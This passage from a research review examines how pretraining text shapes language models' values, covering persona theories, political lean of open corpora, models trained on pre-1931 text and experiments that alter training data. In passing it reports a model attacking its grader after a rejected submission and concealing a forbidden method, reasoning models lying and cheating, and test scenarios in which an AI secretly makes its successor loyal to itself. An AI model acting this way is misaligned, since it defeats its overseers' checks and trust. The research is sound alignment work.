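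However, Minder and colleagues found some features that were specific to post-trained models rather than inherited from pretraining, though these made up less than 1% of the total. These features often concern refusals, false information or questions about the model's emotions, so even a small share could matter a great deal for values. Marks and colleagues also warn that inherited features may be easier to interpret than new ones, in which case researchers using current tools would overestimate how much the Assistant inherits. Even if the pretrained and post-trained models had exactly the same concepts, that wouldn't show which traits the Assistant has.

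### Whether models inherit a human outlook

Cosmos Institute's *Alignment By Default?* (2026) draws an optimistic conclusion from this. It argues that a model can't predict human conversation well without learning its norms: a promise binds the speaker, an accusation calls for a response, and an excuse accepts a standard but claims an exception. The essay calls the result a normative prior, a rough sense of what people do and what counts as a reasonable answer. It argues that post-training then selects from norms the model has already learned, so such models should be at least partly aligned with human values by default.

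The essay responds to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any level of intelligence could be combined with almost any final goal. The essay accepts the thesis as a matter of logic but argues that it is misleading for language models, because they learn their abilities and norms from the same text.

The essay discusses the objection that an actor who can play a saint and a villain equally well is not therefore a saint. Colin Fraser, quoted in Willison (2025), argues more bluntly that Claude is a fictional character and that the real thing is the network that writes Claude's lines. He calls this network the Shoggoth, after a monster from horror fiction, and thinks it "wants" only to produce text likely to please the people who rate it.

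Cosmos Institute replies that a model able to play every part has learned the norms that post-training needs. It adds that even the failures of current models resemble the conduct of people under pressure. Anthropic's Mythos model, for example, tried to attack the model grading its work after a submission was rejected, and in rare cases it hid its use of a forbidden method. The resemblance supports the claim that models learn from human conduct, but it weakens the case for optimism, because a model that has learned how both honest and dishonest employees behave still needs something to determine which it will imitate.

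The essay also cites a March 2026 comparison of how well base and post-trained models predict people's decisions in strategic games. Base models did better by nearly ten to one when the games had several rounds, and post-trained models did better when there was only one. Pretraining had evidently taught the base models a lot about how people cooperate and retaliate, but a model can predict retaliation without being disposed to retaliate itself.

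Fraser's objection also has a limit. If one character appears in nearly every conversation and reliably refuses to deceive people, the assistant has that value in the sense used here, whatever else the network could write. The actor comparison does give good reason to doubt that the value will persist under an unusual prompt or after further training, and experiments can test both cases.

### Goals outside the character

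It is harder to say whether the Assistant's traits are enough to predict what the system does. Marks and colleagues describe a range of views. At one extreme, the network has alien goals of its own and plays the Assistant only while doing so serves those goals. At the other, the network is like an operating system or a set of physical laws: it runs the character but has no goals of its own.

One test of the operating-system view used a coin toss. The input, written in the user's voice, told the model to do one of two tasks depending on the result. Heads meant a probability problem about dice, which Claude Sonnet 4.5 likes, and tails meant helping to poison a city's water, which it strongly dislikes. The text stopped just before the result. Claude Sonnet 4.5 continued with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Across 50 versions of the test, which swapped the tasks and the sides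 of the coin, it favoured whichever side led to the task it preferred. Its base model usually gave each side about 50%.

A pure text predictor should have no preference about a coin, so post-training had changed more than the Assistant's own lines. The network may have acquired preferences like the Assistant's, or the Assistant's traits may have spread to everything the network writes. The experiment doesn't show which happened. Outside the chat format, these models mostly behave like base models, which is evidence against strong hidden goals. For example, when Claude Opus 4.6 was given a request for a poem about cats without the chat format, it continued as though the request were part of a programming file.

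An intermediate possibility is that a simple mechanism chooses which character speaks. Marks and colleagues imagine a model that can imitate Alice, whose knowledge runs to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. Developers train it to answer questions well but to deny knowing about the 2024 Olympics. The model could learn to imitate an Alice who lies, or it could switch to Bob whenever the Olympics come up. If it switches to Bob, the system misleads users even though neither character lies, so a test that looks for signs of lying in the character might miss the deception.

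### Imitation without wanting to imitate

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes gives a different reason for trusting current models more than future ones. In *Foom & Doom 2* (2025), he argues that language models and people imitate in fundamentally different ways. When the next letter in a pretraining text is "a", the update makes the model more likely to output "a" in the same context, so observation turns directly into behaviour. This doesn't happen in a human brain, because predicting the sound of someone's next word is a different task from moving one's own mouth to say it.

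According to Byrnes, people imitate others because they want to, and that desire ultimately comes from rewards in the brain. Seeing an admired friend take up skateboarding makes someone more likely to try it, while seeing a despised acquaintance do it makes them less likely to. A person without social instincts could watch kindness all day and learn only how kind people behave. The comparison between training a model and raising a child therefore has an important limit, because a child can observe a norm without adopting it, while pretraining makes the model reproduce what it observes.

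Byrnes uses this to explain why current assistants seem mostly nice. In human writing, people who act kindly are usually not preparing to betray someone, so a model that imitates the writing tends to continue being kind. The model also picks up human-like desires and habits, because they underlie the behaviour it copies. This supports part of the alignment-by-default argument, but only while imitation remains the main source of the model's behaviour.

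### What heavy reinforcement learning might change

Reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers rewards success however the model achieves it. Byrnes expects this to favour ruthless behaviour over kindness, and cites reports from heavy users that newer reasoning models lie and cheat more than their predecessors. The proportions in Byrnes's diagram of this shift are guesses. Earlier training on human ratings would not have prevented the problem, because raters cannot tell a kind character's answer from that of a character who is kind only until betrayal benefits it.

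Byrnes also argues that pretraining still accounts for nearly all of a current model's ability. In a partly invented example, the chance of producing a correct proof rises from $10^{-50}$ in an untrained network to 0.1% after pretraining and 30% after all post-training. That is about 156 doublings from pretraining and 8 from post-training. But these figures are a poor guide to how much each stage affects values, because changing which character speaks may take only a few doublings. In the Bayes example, a single bad act multiplied the odds of a malicious character by 30, or about five doublings.

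Marks and colleagues think post-training will tend to reuse personas, because adapting a character the model can already imitate is easier than building new goal-seeking machinery. They concede that reinforcement learning can produce such machinery from scratch, as it did in programs that reached superhuman strength at chess and Go without any human games. Although post-training grew substantially in scale in 2025, they did not find that their persona-based account had become less useful for predicting behaviour. They describe this as an intuitive impression and do not report a measurement.

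*Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (Byrnes, 2026) argues that an artificial superintelligence (ASI) that went far beyond human examples would have to search for actions that achieve its goals, and that such a search is ruthless unless designers find a way to restrain it. One reader replied that people pursue goals too but are restrained by their social instincts, so a good enough imitator might also learn that restraint. Byrnes answers that models are good at imitating what a person knows before and after a month of study, but not how the person learns in between. If a system learned on its own for a long time, its behaviour would therefore gradually come to be shaped by results instead of human examples.

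*I'm Bearish On Personas For ASI Safety* (2026) assumes that the persona selection model is roughly right, but is still pessimistic about relying on personas to make superintelligent AI safe. The training text contains no real superintelligent AI for a model to imitate, so the model would have to extrapolate from the characters in that text. Repeated rewards for mathematics and programming are also very unlike the experiences through which people develop their values, and the extrapolation could lead to values that people would never endorse.

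A commenter on that essay objects that a model's abilities would grow in steps, and the motives that training reinforced at each step would mostly carry over to the next, so the model would not suddenly have to guess how a superintelligence behaves. On this view, the greater danger is a character that was only pretending to be good and stops once it has enough power.

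## Comparing models with the text they were trained on

Both the theory of imitation and the persona selection model suggest that a model's values should resemble those in its training text. Most companies keep that text secret, but a few developers have published theirs. Researchers can therefore measure how well the views in a published corpus match those of the model trained on it.

### The political lean of open training data

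In *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) did this for political opinions. They chose three models whose training texts barely overlap: Olmo 3; Falcon 2, trained on a web collection called RefinedWeb; and Pythia, trained on an older mixed collection called the Pile. For Olmo 3, they could also examine the midtraining and post-training data. They took between 145,000 and 474,000 English documents from each of the six datasets, leaving out collections of code and mathematics.

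Two open models, Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.5, sorted the documents into left-leaning, right-leaning and neutral. The researchers tested this method on 2,923 American news articles that people had already labelled. It found 59% of the left-leaning articles and 75% of the right-leaning ones, and about four in five of its left and right labels were correct. On 145 documents from Olmo 3's pretraining text, it found 81% and 89%. It missed more left-leaning than right-leaning documents in both tests, so the true left-leaning share is probably somewhat higher than these results:

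| Dataset | Use | Left-leaning | Right-leaning | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolma 3 | Olmo 3 pretraining | 3.84% | 2.17% | 1.8 |
| Dolmino 3 | Olmo 3 midtraining | 3.06% | 1.85% | 1.7 |
| RefinedWeb | Falcon 2 pretraining | 3.13% | 1.38% | 2.3 |
| The Pile | Pythia pretraining | 4.46% | 1.75% | 2.6 |
| Dolci SFT | Olmo 3 fine-tuning on demonstrations | 2.27% | 0.36% | 6.3 |
| Dolci DPO | Olmo 3 preference optimisation | 1.88% | 0.42% | 4.5 |

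Left-leaning documents outnumber right-leaning ones in every dataset, though at most about 6% of documents lean either way. The post-training data contains less political text than the pretraining data, but its political text leans further left.

As a check, the researchers used web addresses to count documents from news outlets. Left-leaning outlets supplied 1.34% of RefinedWeb's documents and right-leaning outlets 0.22%. But their list contained 74 left-leaning outlets and only 20 right-leaning ones, which accounts for part of the gap.

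To compare the data with the models, the researchers scored both on eight policies: a larger welfare state, more environmental protection, a liberal society, an open foreign policy, a liberal economy, restrictive migration rules, restrictive public finances, and law and order. GPT-5.4 mini, a small OpenAI model, judged whether documents supported or opposed each policy. The score for a policy is

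$$S = \frac{\text{supporting} - \text{opposing}}{\text{supporting} + \text{opposing}}$$

so 60 supporting documents and 20 opposing ones give a score of 0.5.

The researchers tested the models on 239 statements from voting advice services in seven European countries. One proposes free childcare for at least three days a week. They combined six wordings of each statement with twelve sets of instructions and drew 30 answers to each combination, or 2,160 answers per statement. They then averaged the answers to give each model a score between −1 and 1 on each policy.

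The positions expressed in the models' answers and in the corpora were mostly on the same side. They favored the first four policies in the list and opposed the next three, but most leaned only weakly for or against law and order. Across the eight policies, the correlation between a model's scores and those of its training data averaged 0.88, where 1 is a perfect linear match. It was 0.92 for Olmo 3's base model and its pretraining text, and 0.88 for Falcon 2. Pythia's correlation of 0.66 was not statistically significant, which the researchers attribute to its many invalid answers.

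### What eight issues can show

With only eight data points, a correlation has to exceed about 0.71 to be significant at the usual 5% level. The eight policies are also not independent tests. People on the left tend to support a larger welfare state and more environmental protection and to oppose tighter migration rules, so a general political leaning determines the direction of most of the scores.

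Suppose a model and a corpus take the same side on seven policies and no side on law and order. If the strength of each of the seven positions were chosen at random between 0.3 and 0.9, separately for the model and the corpus, their correlation would still average about 0.93. The observed 0.88 therefore shows mainly that the models and the corpora both lean left. It is weak evidence of whether a model copies the finer balance of opinion in its text.

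It also doesn't show that a model got its views from its own corpus. The scores of the four pretraining and midtraining corpora correlate with one another at 0.96 on average. If a model $M$ has a known correlation with its own corpus $A$, and $A$ with another corpus $B$, then the correlation between $M$ and $B$ can't fall below

$$r_{MB} \ge r_{MA}\,r_{AB} - \sqrt{(1-r_{MA}^2)(1-r_{AB}^2)}$$

Olmo 3's views have a correlation of 0.92 with those in its own training corpus, and the two corpora have a correlation of 0.96 with each other. Given these figures, the correlation between Olmo 3 and the other corpus must be at least 0.77. The model's views would match a corpus it had never seen almost as well as they match its own.

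The labels are another weakness. When two people labelled the same 200 documents, their chance-corrected agreement was high for environmental protection (0.89) but only moderate for public finances (0.48). GPT-5.4 mini then labelled the rest, and many studies have found that large commercial models lean left. If such a model tends to label a neutral account of climate policy as support for it, the labels will lean the same way as other models' answers, even if those models picked up nothing from the text. The definitions of left and right also differ, since the instructions for sorting documents were based on America's Democrats and Republicans, while the statements came from European elections.

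Fine-tuning data is often written by models, so the ratio of 6.3 may also reflect the leanings of earlier assistants more than those of human writers.

The best evidence for an effect of pretraining is that Olmo 3's base model already leaned in the same directions as the later versions, though less consistently. Ceron and colleagues acknowledge that their results are correlational. A direct test would require changing the training text and retraining the model.

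### The same pretraining, different preferences

*In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (Khan, Amani and colleagues, 2026) examines which sources twelve models prefer, and reports that two models built on the same base had different preferences. If a model simply absorbed the balance of its pretraining text, those two should have favoured the same sources. In one test, the researchers gave a model two news stories with the same content, attributed them to different outlets, and asked which story met higher journalistic standards. A model without preferences would choose each outlet about half the time.

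Larger models had strong preferences, and their rankings of the outlets largely agreed. Khan and colleagues suggest that this agreement may come from overlapping web text in the models' training data. But two models built on Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, had markedly different preferences. One was Meta's assistant version, and the other had learned from the written reasoning of DeepSeek R1. The two models share the same pretraining text, so how often each outlet appears in it can't explain the difference.

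Raw counts also can't explain preferences that change with the subject. The models chose papers attributed to the *New England Journal of Medicine* 96% of the time when the subject was health, but 19% when it was computer vision. The journal's frequency in the training text is the same in both cases. What people write about a source, and in what context, probably matters more than how often they mention it.

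When the researchers asked models directly which sources they preferred, the answers often differed from the choices the models made between stories. For example, when asked, GPT-4.1 mini seemed to prefer accounts with fewer followers, but when choosing between stories, it gave more weight to accounts with many followers. The political comparison calls for caution because it relies entirely on models' stated opinions.

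### Models trained only on old text

The modern corpora are too similar for a comparison between them to show much about the influence of any one. Text from a century ago differs from them far more, and several groups have trained models only on such text. If the developers kept later material out, any moral view these models express can't have come from the modern web.

Prompting a modern model to imitate the past doesn't reliably produce convincing period prose. In *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?*, Underwood, Nelson and Wilkens (2025) asked GPT-4o to continue passages from books published between 1905 and 1914. A program trained to date prose placed most of GPT-4o's continuations in the twenty-first century, and giving the model twenty example passages instead of one didn't help. A smaller version fine-tuned on period text fooled the program, but expert readers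 asked to pick the authentic passage out of four chose correctly 56% of the time and chose the fine-tuned model's version 30% of the time.

The same researchers used GPT-1914, a small model trained from scratch on old books, whose continuations the program dated correctly on the whole. Later models have used more text:

| Model | Training text | Tokens | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1914 | English books, 1880–1914 | 26.5 billion | 0.77 billion |
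| talkie | English print up to 1930 | 260 billion | 13 billion |
| TypewriterLM | English, 1700–1913 | 54 billion | 7.2 billion |
| Ranke-4B | Several versions, ending between 1913 and 1946 | 80 billion | 4 billion |
| Wieszcz-XIX | Polish, 1800–1918 | 6.7 billion | 0.05 to 0.35 billion |

Nick Levine, David Duvenaud and Alec Radford trained talkie on books, newspapers, scientific journals, patents and court decisions. They read the scanned pages with conventional text-recognition software, because newer AI tools can insert modern facts into old text. They also released a second model with the same design and training budget, trained on the modern web. This model is a much better comparison than an ordinary chatbot, because the training text is the main difference between it and talkie.

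*Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) tested both twins with questions based on 187 texts from 1831 to 1930. A model passed a question if it gave the authentic answer a higher probability than the false or anachronistic alternatives. On questions that involved filling a gap in a passage, talkie passed 39.5% and its modern twin 18.2%. On questions that involved predicting what a particular kind of writer would say on a subject, talkie passed 24.9% and its twin 13.6%. Changing the training text clearly changed which answers the model gave a high probability. But some of the gap reflects only style, because the probability of a long answer depends on its wording as well as the opinions it expresses.

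### Moral judgements from before 1931

*Time Machine Experiments* (Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues, 2026) compared talkie's moral judgements with those of GPT-5.5. The researchers mainly wanted to know whether talking to talkie would change how participants saw the past. To prepare, they turned twelve old survey questions into unfinished sentences about acts such as spanking a child or a married woman taking a job when her husband can support her. Each model completed the sentences with a verdict and a reason. The researchers drew 25 samples per sentence and generally used the most common verdict.

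The two models gave opposing answers on ten of the twelve subjects. Talkie gave answers defending the death penalty for murder because no punishment could be too severe for so dreadful a crime, justifying spanking because it stops a child from doing worse, and predicting that marriages between people of different races would fail. Its samples on spanking and euthanasia were split between approval and disapproval, which is what a faithful copy would produce if its sources disagreed.

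Ten out of twelve can't be read as an estimate of how much morality has changed, because the researchers chose contested subjects and, for some of them, looked for questions on which public opinion had moved furthest. GPT-5.5 also avoided taking a side in 94 of 300 initial samples, so the researchers forced it to choose. It is much more capable than talkie and has had extensive post-training, and either difference could account for some of the disagreement. Talkie's modern twin would have been a closer comparison.

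For eight of the subjects, Yakura and colleagues could compare talkie's verdict with the oldest available opinion poll. Talkie matched the majority on five. Tossing a coin would do at least that well 36% of the time, so this is weak evidence that talkie represents public opinion. The polls also date from 1936 or later, after the model's training text ends. A mismatch could mean that opinion had changed by then, that printed opinion differed from public opinion, or that the model had learned its text badly.

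Models trained on old text can also misunderstand a question. An early version of the sentence about abortion referred to ending a pregnancy, which talkie interpreted as childbirth, so the researchers had to reword it. Participants also noticed in conversation that talkie endorsed equality in general but made judgements about particular groups that were inconsistent with it. A test of general principles alone would have missed this inconsistency.

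### Prejudice in the Polish models

In *Wieszcz-XIX*, Kocur (2026) trained three small models on Polish text from 1800 to 1918, mostly from newspapers and magazines. Given the period phrase "The Jewish question in Galicia", the middle-sized model produced a hostile stereotype of a Jewish tavern-keeper who spreads drunkenness and is unfit for public office. The largest model produced text in the style of a population study, with invented figures that contradicted each other.

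These prompts named the subject, so they show only that the models had learned this kind of writing. To find out how often prejudice appears without such a cue, Kocur gave the largest model 2,577 openings that mentioned no national, ethnic or religious group. About 12% of the continuations mentioned one. Kocur read 32 of these, chosen at random, and judged three to be prejudiced. This implies a rate of roughly 1% of all continuations, but three cases are too few for a precise estimate. Researchers would need to read real newspaper passages in the same way to tell whether the model reproduces, exaggerates or tones down the prejudice in its sources.

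Kocur also asked five modern language models to judge the continuations. Even with written criteria, the share they called prejudiced ranged from 6% to 40%. Labels for political stance may be easier to agree on, but this range shows how much a result can depend on which model does the labelling.

Spelling allows a cleaner comparison between the Polish models and their text. Writers of the period spelled the ending of many words either *-cya* or *-cja*, and the *-cja* form later became standard. In a sample of text kept out of training, 33% of these words had the *-cja* form. The largest model used it 27% of the time, a difference within the margin of error. When Kocur put four passages with only the older spelling before the prompt, the model's share of *-cja* fell to 3%. The model had learned both the overall mix and how to adjust to a particular writer.

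A modern Polish model, Bielik, still used *-cja* 45% of the time after the same four passages, down from 96%. Spelling is a convention, not a value, but the result shows how strongly the effects of pretraining can persist when a prompt works against them.

### How modern facts and attitudes get in

Keeping later text out of an old corpus is difficult because library catalogues often give misleading dates. Kocur removed thousands of documents before training, including 331 that contained the name Hitler. Known later text still makes up between 0.04% and 0.38% of the corpus, much of it in modern translations of older works.

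*A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem with TypewriterLM. Nearly 98% of the model's text comes from books in Harvard's library collections, where the catalogue may date a journal by its first issue. Later volumes therefore got through the filter, and the model could describe the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918 and the US Civil Rights Act of 1964. Talkie, whose text is supposed to stop in 1930, correctly named the American president of 1936. Such cases are rare. In the paper's test, no historical model showed real knowledge of more than 0.9% of later events.

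Attitudes in a model's output are harder to trace to their source than facts. If the output describes the Civil Rights Act of 1964, the training data must include text written after 1913. If it includes an argument for racial equality, the argument could come from a later document or from one of the many people who made it before 1913. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that their tests may miss modern social values that have leaked into the training data.

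Post-training can also introduce modern attitudes, because modern models usually write the example answers or rate the quality of answers. The team behind talkie used AI feedback, and the developer of GPT-1900, another historical model, used answers written by modern models. Luo and colleagues argue that asking a modern model to write in an old style does not solve the problem, because its habits of language and thought remain in the answers.

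For TypewriterLM, researchers assembled answers from passages written before 1914. An answer could contain only words from its source passage, apart from common function words such as "the". But Claude wrote the first thousand questions, and a language model decided which answers were good enough to keep, so the selection could still have favored passages that agree with modern opinion.

It is unclear how far this problem affects the moral comparison, because Yakura and colleagues describe the talkie model they used as instruction-tuned in one place and as not instruction-tuned in another. If it was tuned, some of its moral judgements may have shifted towards modern ones, and the comparison would understate the difference made by the older text.

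### Print, belief and conduct

Even a model that imitated an old corpus perfectly would represent only people whose words someone published, preserved and scanned. Records of trials at the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court, contain the speech of many people who never wrote a book, but they make up only 0.07% of TypewriterLM's text. One library in Kraków supplied almost four fifths of the Polish corpus, so what it collected affects which newspapers the model imitates.

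Writers from the same period also disagreed. *Chronologic* includes a question about the British politician Thomas Macaulay's role in bringing Western education to India. A British government commission of 1882 gave Macaulay much of the credit, while the Indian nationalist historian Baman Das Basu wrote in 1922 that Indians themselves had led the effort. A model that gave one "historical" answer would misrepresent at least one of them. Underwood and colleagues deliberately looked for books by women, a formerly enslaved man and authors published in Asia, but they warn that published writing still overrepresents the experience of elites.

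The written record of how people behaved is even less complete. A manual of manners from 1910 describes how its author thought people should behave, and it may condemn behaviour that a novel from the same year treats as normal. Neither book shows how common that behaviour was. A newspaper that ran antisemitic columns shows what its editor was willing to print, but not how many readers agreed or how they treated their Jewish neighbours. A model trained on that newspaper can't recover this information, however accurately it predicts the next word.

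## Experiments that change the pretraining text

Researchers can test whether training text causes a model's behaviour by training several models in the same way on different text. Consistent differences in the models' behaviour must come from the text or from chance differences between training runs. Each version of the text requires training a new model from scratch, which is expensive, so researchers have mostly run these experiments on small models.

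### Labelling text by preference

An early example is *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (Korbak, Shi and colleagues, 2023). The team trained models of 124 million parameters on 3.3 billion tokens and tried to stop them from producing three kinds of undesirable text: insults and threats, personal information, and badly formatted Python code. The method that worked best overall was conditional training. To reduce insults, for example, a classifier scores each sentence of the training text for toxicity, and a program puts a "good" or "bad" label in front of the sentence. The model then learns to predict the labels and the sentences together:

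$$L(\theta) = -\sum_i \log p_\theta(c^i, x^i \mid c^{<i}, x^{<i})$$

Here $x^i$ is sentence number $i$ and $c^i$ is its label. The model still learns how abusive people write, but it also learns that their sentences follow a "bad" label. To get acceptable text, the user starts the model's output with a "good" label.

Suppose the finder of a lost wallet returns it in 70 of 100 stories and keeps it in the other 30, and a classifier labels 90% of each kind correctly as "good" or "bad". The classifier then labels 66 stories "good", and the finder returns the wallet in 63 of them. After a "good" label, the model should therefore predict a return about 95% of the time. Deleting the 34 stories labeled "bad" would produce the same 95%, but the model would learn nothing from them.

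Korbak and colleagues scored the model's output with a classifier that estimates the probability that a text is toxic. Conditional training cut the average score from 0.0141 to 0.0011. Filtering also worked well, but it noticeably reduced general ability in the experiments on personal information and code. The toxicity classifier had also labelled the training text, so the models may partly have learned to avoid what that classifier detects.

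The team also tried ordinary pretraining for the first 50% or 90% of the text, followed by training with feedback on the rest. Neither version worked as well as labelling from the start. The models with late labels were also trained on fewer labels, so this doesn't show that early labels matter more than late ones.

In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) later used a similar label in a model about fourteen times larger. They inserted a warning marker into harmful passages during pretraining. During generation, they discarded continuations that the model predicted would probably lead to the marker. They then fine-tuned the model on school mathematics, which often weakens a model's refusals despite being unrelated to safety. Afterwards, the model complied with about 8% of harmful requests, compared with about 30% when the team introduced the marker only in post-training.

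### Text about how AI behaves

*Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) has a broader target than insults or harmful requests. It examines whether descriptions of AI systems in the training text influence how a model behaves when it is told that it is an AI. Many of these descriptions, from science fiction to safety research, show AI deceiving people or seeking power. If a model learns from them that an AI assistant would probably do the same, warnings about such behavior could help cause it. Tice and colleagues call this self-fulfilling misalignment, a term from a 2025 essay by Alex Turner. In the persona selection model's terms, the text would change the pretraining prior for the Assistant character.

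They compared four models with 6.9 billion parameters each. Every model went through pretraining on 500 billion tokens of web text and midtraining on another 50 billion:

- The baseline used the ordinary text.
- The filtered model used text from which a program had removed most discussion of AI.
- A third model used the ordinary text plus synthetic documents about AI systems behaving badly.
- A fourth used the ordinary text plus synthetic documents about AI systems behaving well.

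The filter removed any document that contained certain terms, such as "HAL 9000", "OpenAI" or "large language models". It also removed documents that combined a word like "robot" with a negative word like "kills" or "dangerous". Together, these rules removed 9.3% of the pretraining documents and 7.9% of the midtraining documents, which the team replaced by repeating documents that remained. The filter was deliberately broad and removed, for example, a news report about a university discussion of military ethics.

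The synthetic documents made up about 1% of the training tokens. Six language models wrote them as research papers, news articles, lectures and stories. Many of the good examples describe an AI that considers a harmful action, sees why it might be useful, and decides against it.

Tice and colleagues tested the models on 4,174 questions with two options each. In one question, an AI is designing its successor and can either give it the goals that the developers specified or secretly make it loyal to the AI's own goals. The second option is misaligned, meaning it goes against what the developers intend. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote 2,671 main questions from essays, blog posts and podcasts about AI safety, and 1,503 more from a textbook. The synthetic documents covered situations like those in the main questions, with an average of nearly 3,000 good and 3,000 bad documents per question. The team did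 not use the textbook questions to generate documents, so that they could see whether any effect would carry over to situations the documents did not cover.

The base models chose the misaligned option at these rates, averaged over four wordings and both orders of the options:

| Training text | Main questions | Withheld questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| AI discussion filtered out | 31% | 22% |
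| Bad examples added | 51% | 40% |
| Good examples added | 9% | 6% |

The filtered model provides the most evidence about human writing, because its training text differs from the baseline's mainly in leaving out what human authors wrote about AI. Removing this writing lowered the misaligned share by 14 points on the main questions and 18 on the withheld ones. But the filter removed neutral and favourable discussion of AI along with the warnings, so the experiment can't show that removing the warnings alone caused the drop.

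The good examples had a much larger effect, and it carried over almost completely to the withheld questions. Those questions had the same format, author and general subject as the main ones, so the model could have done well on them by learning that an AI picks whichever option sounds more obedient, without learning much about why.

### How near these rates are to guessing

A model that guessed would choose the misaligned option half the time. So would one that always picked the first option, because the team presented every question in both orders. The baseline could therefore score 45% without favouring harmful behaviour in almost half of all situations. For example, a model that guessed on four fifths of the questions and picked the misaligned option on a quarter of the rest would get the same score. The baseline tended to favour one position in the list more than the other models did,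 which makes this explanation more plausible.

The 51% for the model with bad examples is also what guessing would produce, so it is weak evidence for self-fulfilling misalignment. Better evidence comes from models that received the bad examples late. Tice and colleagues tried adding the documents only during midtraining, or only in an extra billion tokens of training after it, half of which were synthetic documents. In both cases, the model saw about a tenth as many synthetic tokens as when the documents were present throughout. The last column shows the same models after post-training, with no instructions about how an assistant should behave:

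| Documents added | When | Base model | After post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 44.7% | 34.9% |
| Good | Throughout | 9.2% | 13.2% |
| Good | Midtraining only | 6.0% | 24.2% |
| Good | Final billion tokens | 0.9% | 15.2% |
| Bad | Throughout | 50.8% | 26.9% |
| Bad | Midtraining only | 67.2% | 44.6% |
| Bad | Final billion tokens | 73.5% | 45.7% |

The model chose the misaligned option 73.5% of the time, more often than it would have by guessing. On the withheld questions it did so 67.9% of the time, so the bad examples also affected its answers about situations the documents had not described.

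### What remains after post-training

All the models went through the same post-training, on about 2.15 million example conversations and more than 250,000 preference pairs. Post-training narrowed the differences between the models but did not remove them. When the instructions called the model "a helpful, honest, and harmless AI assistant", the share of misaligned answers to the main questions was 34% for the baseline, 28% for the filtered model, 21% for the model with bad examples throughout and 9% for the one with good examples throughout.

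Without that instruction, post-training made the models trained on good examples slightly to considerably worse than their base models. The model that received the good examples last went from 0.9% to 15.2%. Tice and colleagues think this happened because the safety examples in post-training dealt mainly with misuse by people, such as requests for dangerous information, whereas the synthetic documents dealt with an AI's own deception and power-seeking.

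Late insertion still appeals to developers because they can apply it to an existing base model. Measured after post-training, adding the good examples in the final billion tokens gave about 91% of the improvement from adding them throughout. Adding them only in midtraining gave 49%, or 81% with instructions to be a helpful, honest and harmless assistant. Oddly, midtraining did worse than the shorter stage after it, and the paper doesn't explain why.

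Models trained with good examples were somewhat less capable. Across seven standard tests, the average score after post-training was 49% for the baseline, 45% for the model with good examples throughout and 47% for those that received them late. Losses on some individual tests were larger. On a test of everyday physical reasoning, the score fell from 66% to 55% with good examples throughout. It fell to 54% with bad examples throughout, so the moral content of the documents was probably not the cause.

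### Why adding good examples beat removing bad ones

The simplest explanation is that filtering doesn't teach the model what an AI should do. The filtered model had read very little about AI systems in difficult situations, and its answers to personality questions were closer to chance than the other models' answers. The good examples gave the model a specific character to imitate.

The existing proportion of good and bad portrayals may also matter. Suppose the web had 100 passages about AI, and 90 showed it behaving badly. Adding 100 bad passages would raise the bad share only from 90% to 95%, while adding 100 good ones would lower it to 45%. Tice and colleagues found few favourable portrayals when they labelled documents to test their filter, but they did not measure the share on the web as a whole. Proportions can't be the full explanation, because a much smaller number of bad examples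 had a large effect when they came late in training.

The comparison between adding and removing text was also uneven, because the synthetic documents directly addressed the situations in the test thousands of times, while the filter wasn't aimed at the test questions. In a separate experiment, the team added public-domain fiction rewritten to include a kind AI character, such as a version of *Huckleberry Finn* with a loyal AI companion. These stories reduced misaligned answers far less than the targeted documents did. The team suggests that most of a novel's text is plot and scenery, and that a small model may not be able to apply a lesson from such a story to a decision about its own successor.

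Combining the two methods brought little extra benefit. With good examples throughout, filtering lowered the base model's misalignment rate from 9.2% to 4.2%, but the filtered and unfiltered versions were about equal after post-training.

Maini and colleagues had already found that removing bad text can backfire. They trained models of 1.7 billion parameters on different versions of a web corpus, gave them all safety training, and then fine-tuned them on mathematics. The table shows how often the resulting models complied with harmful requests:

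| Pretraining text | Harmful requests that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 38.8% |
| Only the safest documents | 43.8% |
| Safest documents and rewritten harmful ones | 33.6% |
| The same, with refusals added | 25.1% |
| The same, with moral lessons added | 20.0% |

A language model produced the rewritten documents by keeping the facts of harmful texts and explaining what was wrong. It turned a web page about a postcard of a lynching into a conversation in which a parent tells a child about racism. The refusals are dialogues in which one speaker asks for something harmful and the other declines and says why. The moral lessons give the same reasons in the form of articles.

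In Maini and colleagues' figures, the moral lessons account for the smallest of the three reductions (5.1 points, against 8.5 for the refusals and 10.2 for the rewritten documents), although the team credits them with the largest gain. The team added each kind of text to the ones before it and did not test the lessons alone, so the order may also have affected the result. Moral explanations in pretraining seem to help, but these figures don't show that they work better than examples of refusals.

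### When bad text makes a model easier to correct

The result for the model trained on bad examples throughout pretraining is harder to explain. The model was slightly worse than the baseline before post-training but clearly better afterwards, at 27% compared with the baseline's 35%. Tice and colleagues cite an earlier result on toxic language as a possible explanation.

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, trained one-billion-parameter models on clean web text mixed with posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abusive language. They kept the amount of clean text constant and raised the forum's share from 0% to 25% in steps of five points, training two models at each step. They then tried several ways of reducing toxicity. One of them, steering, pushes the network's internal activity away from a direction associated with toxic text. The scores below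 run from 0 to 100, and lower is better:

| Method of reducing toxicity | Clean text only | 10% from 4chan |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| Instruction to be respectful | 32.1 | 29.1 |
| Fine-tuning on demonstrations | 39.3 | 37.6 |
| Preference optimisation | 38.9 | 27.5 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |

Adding 4chan posts to the training text made the untreated model more toxic, as the theory of imitation predicts. But every detoxification method worked better on this model than on one trained only on clean text. Stronger steering lowered the toxicity score to 2.6 but made the model noticeably worse at predicting ordinary text. The benefit of steering began to shrink when more than 10% of the training text came from 4chan.

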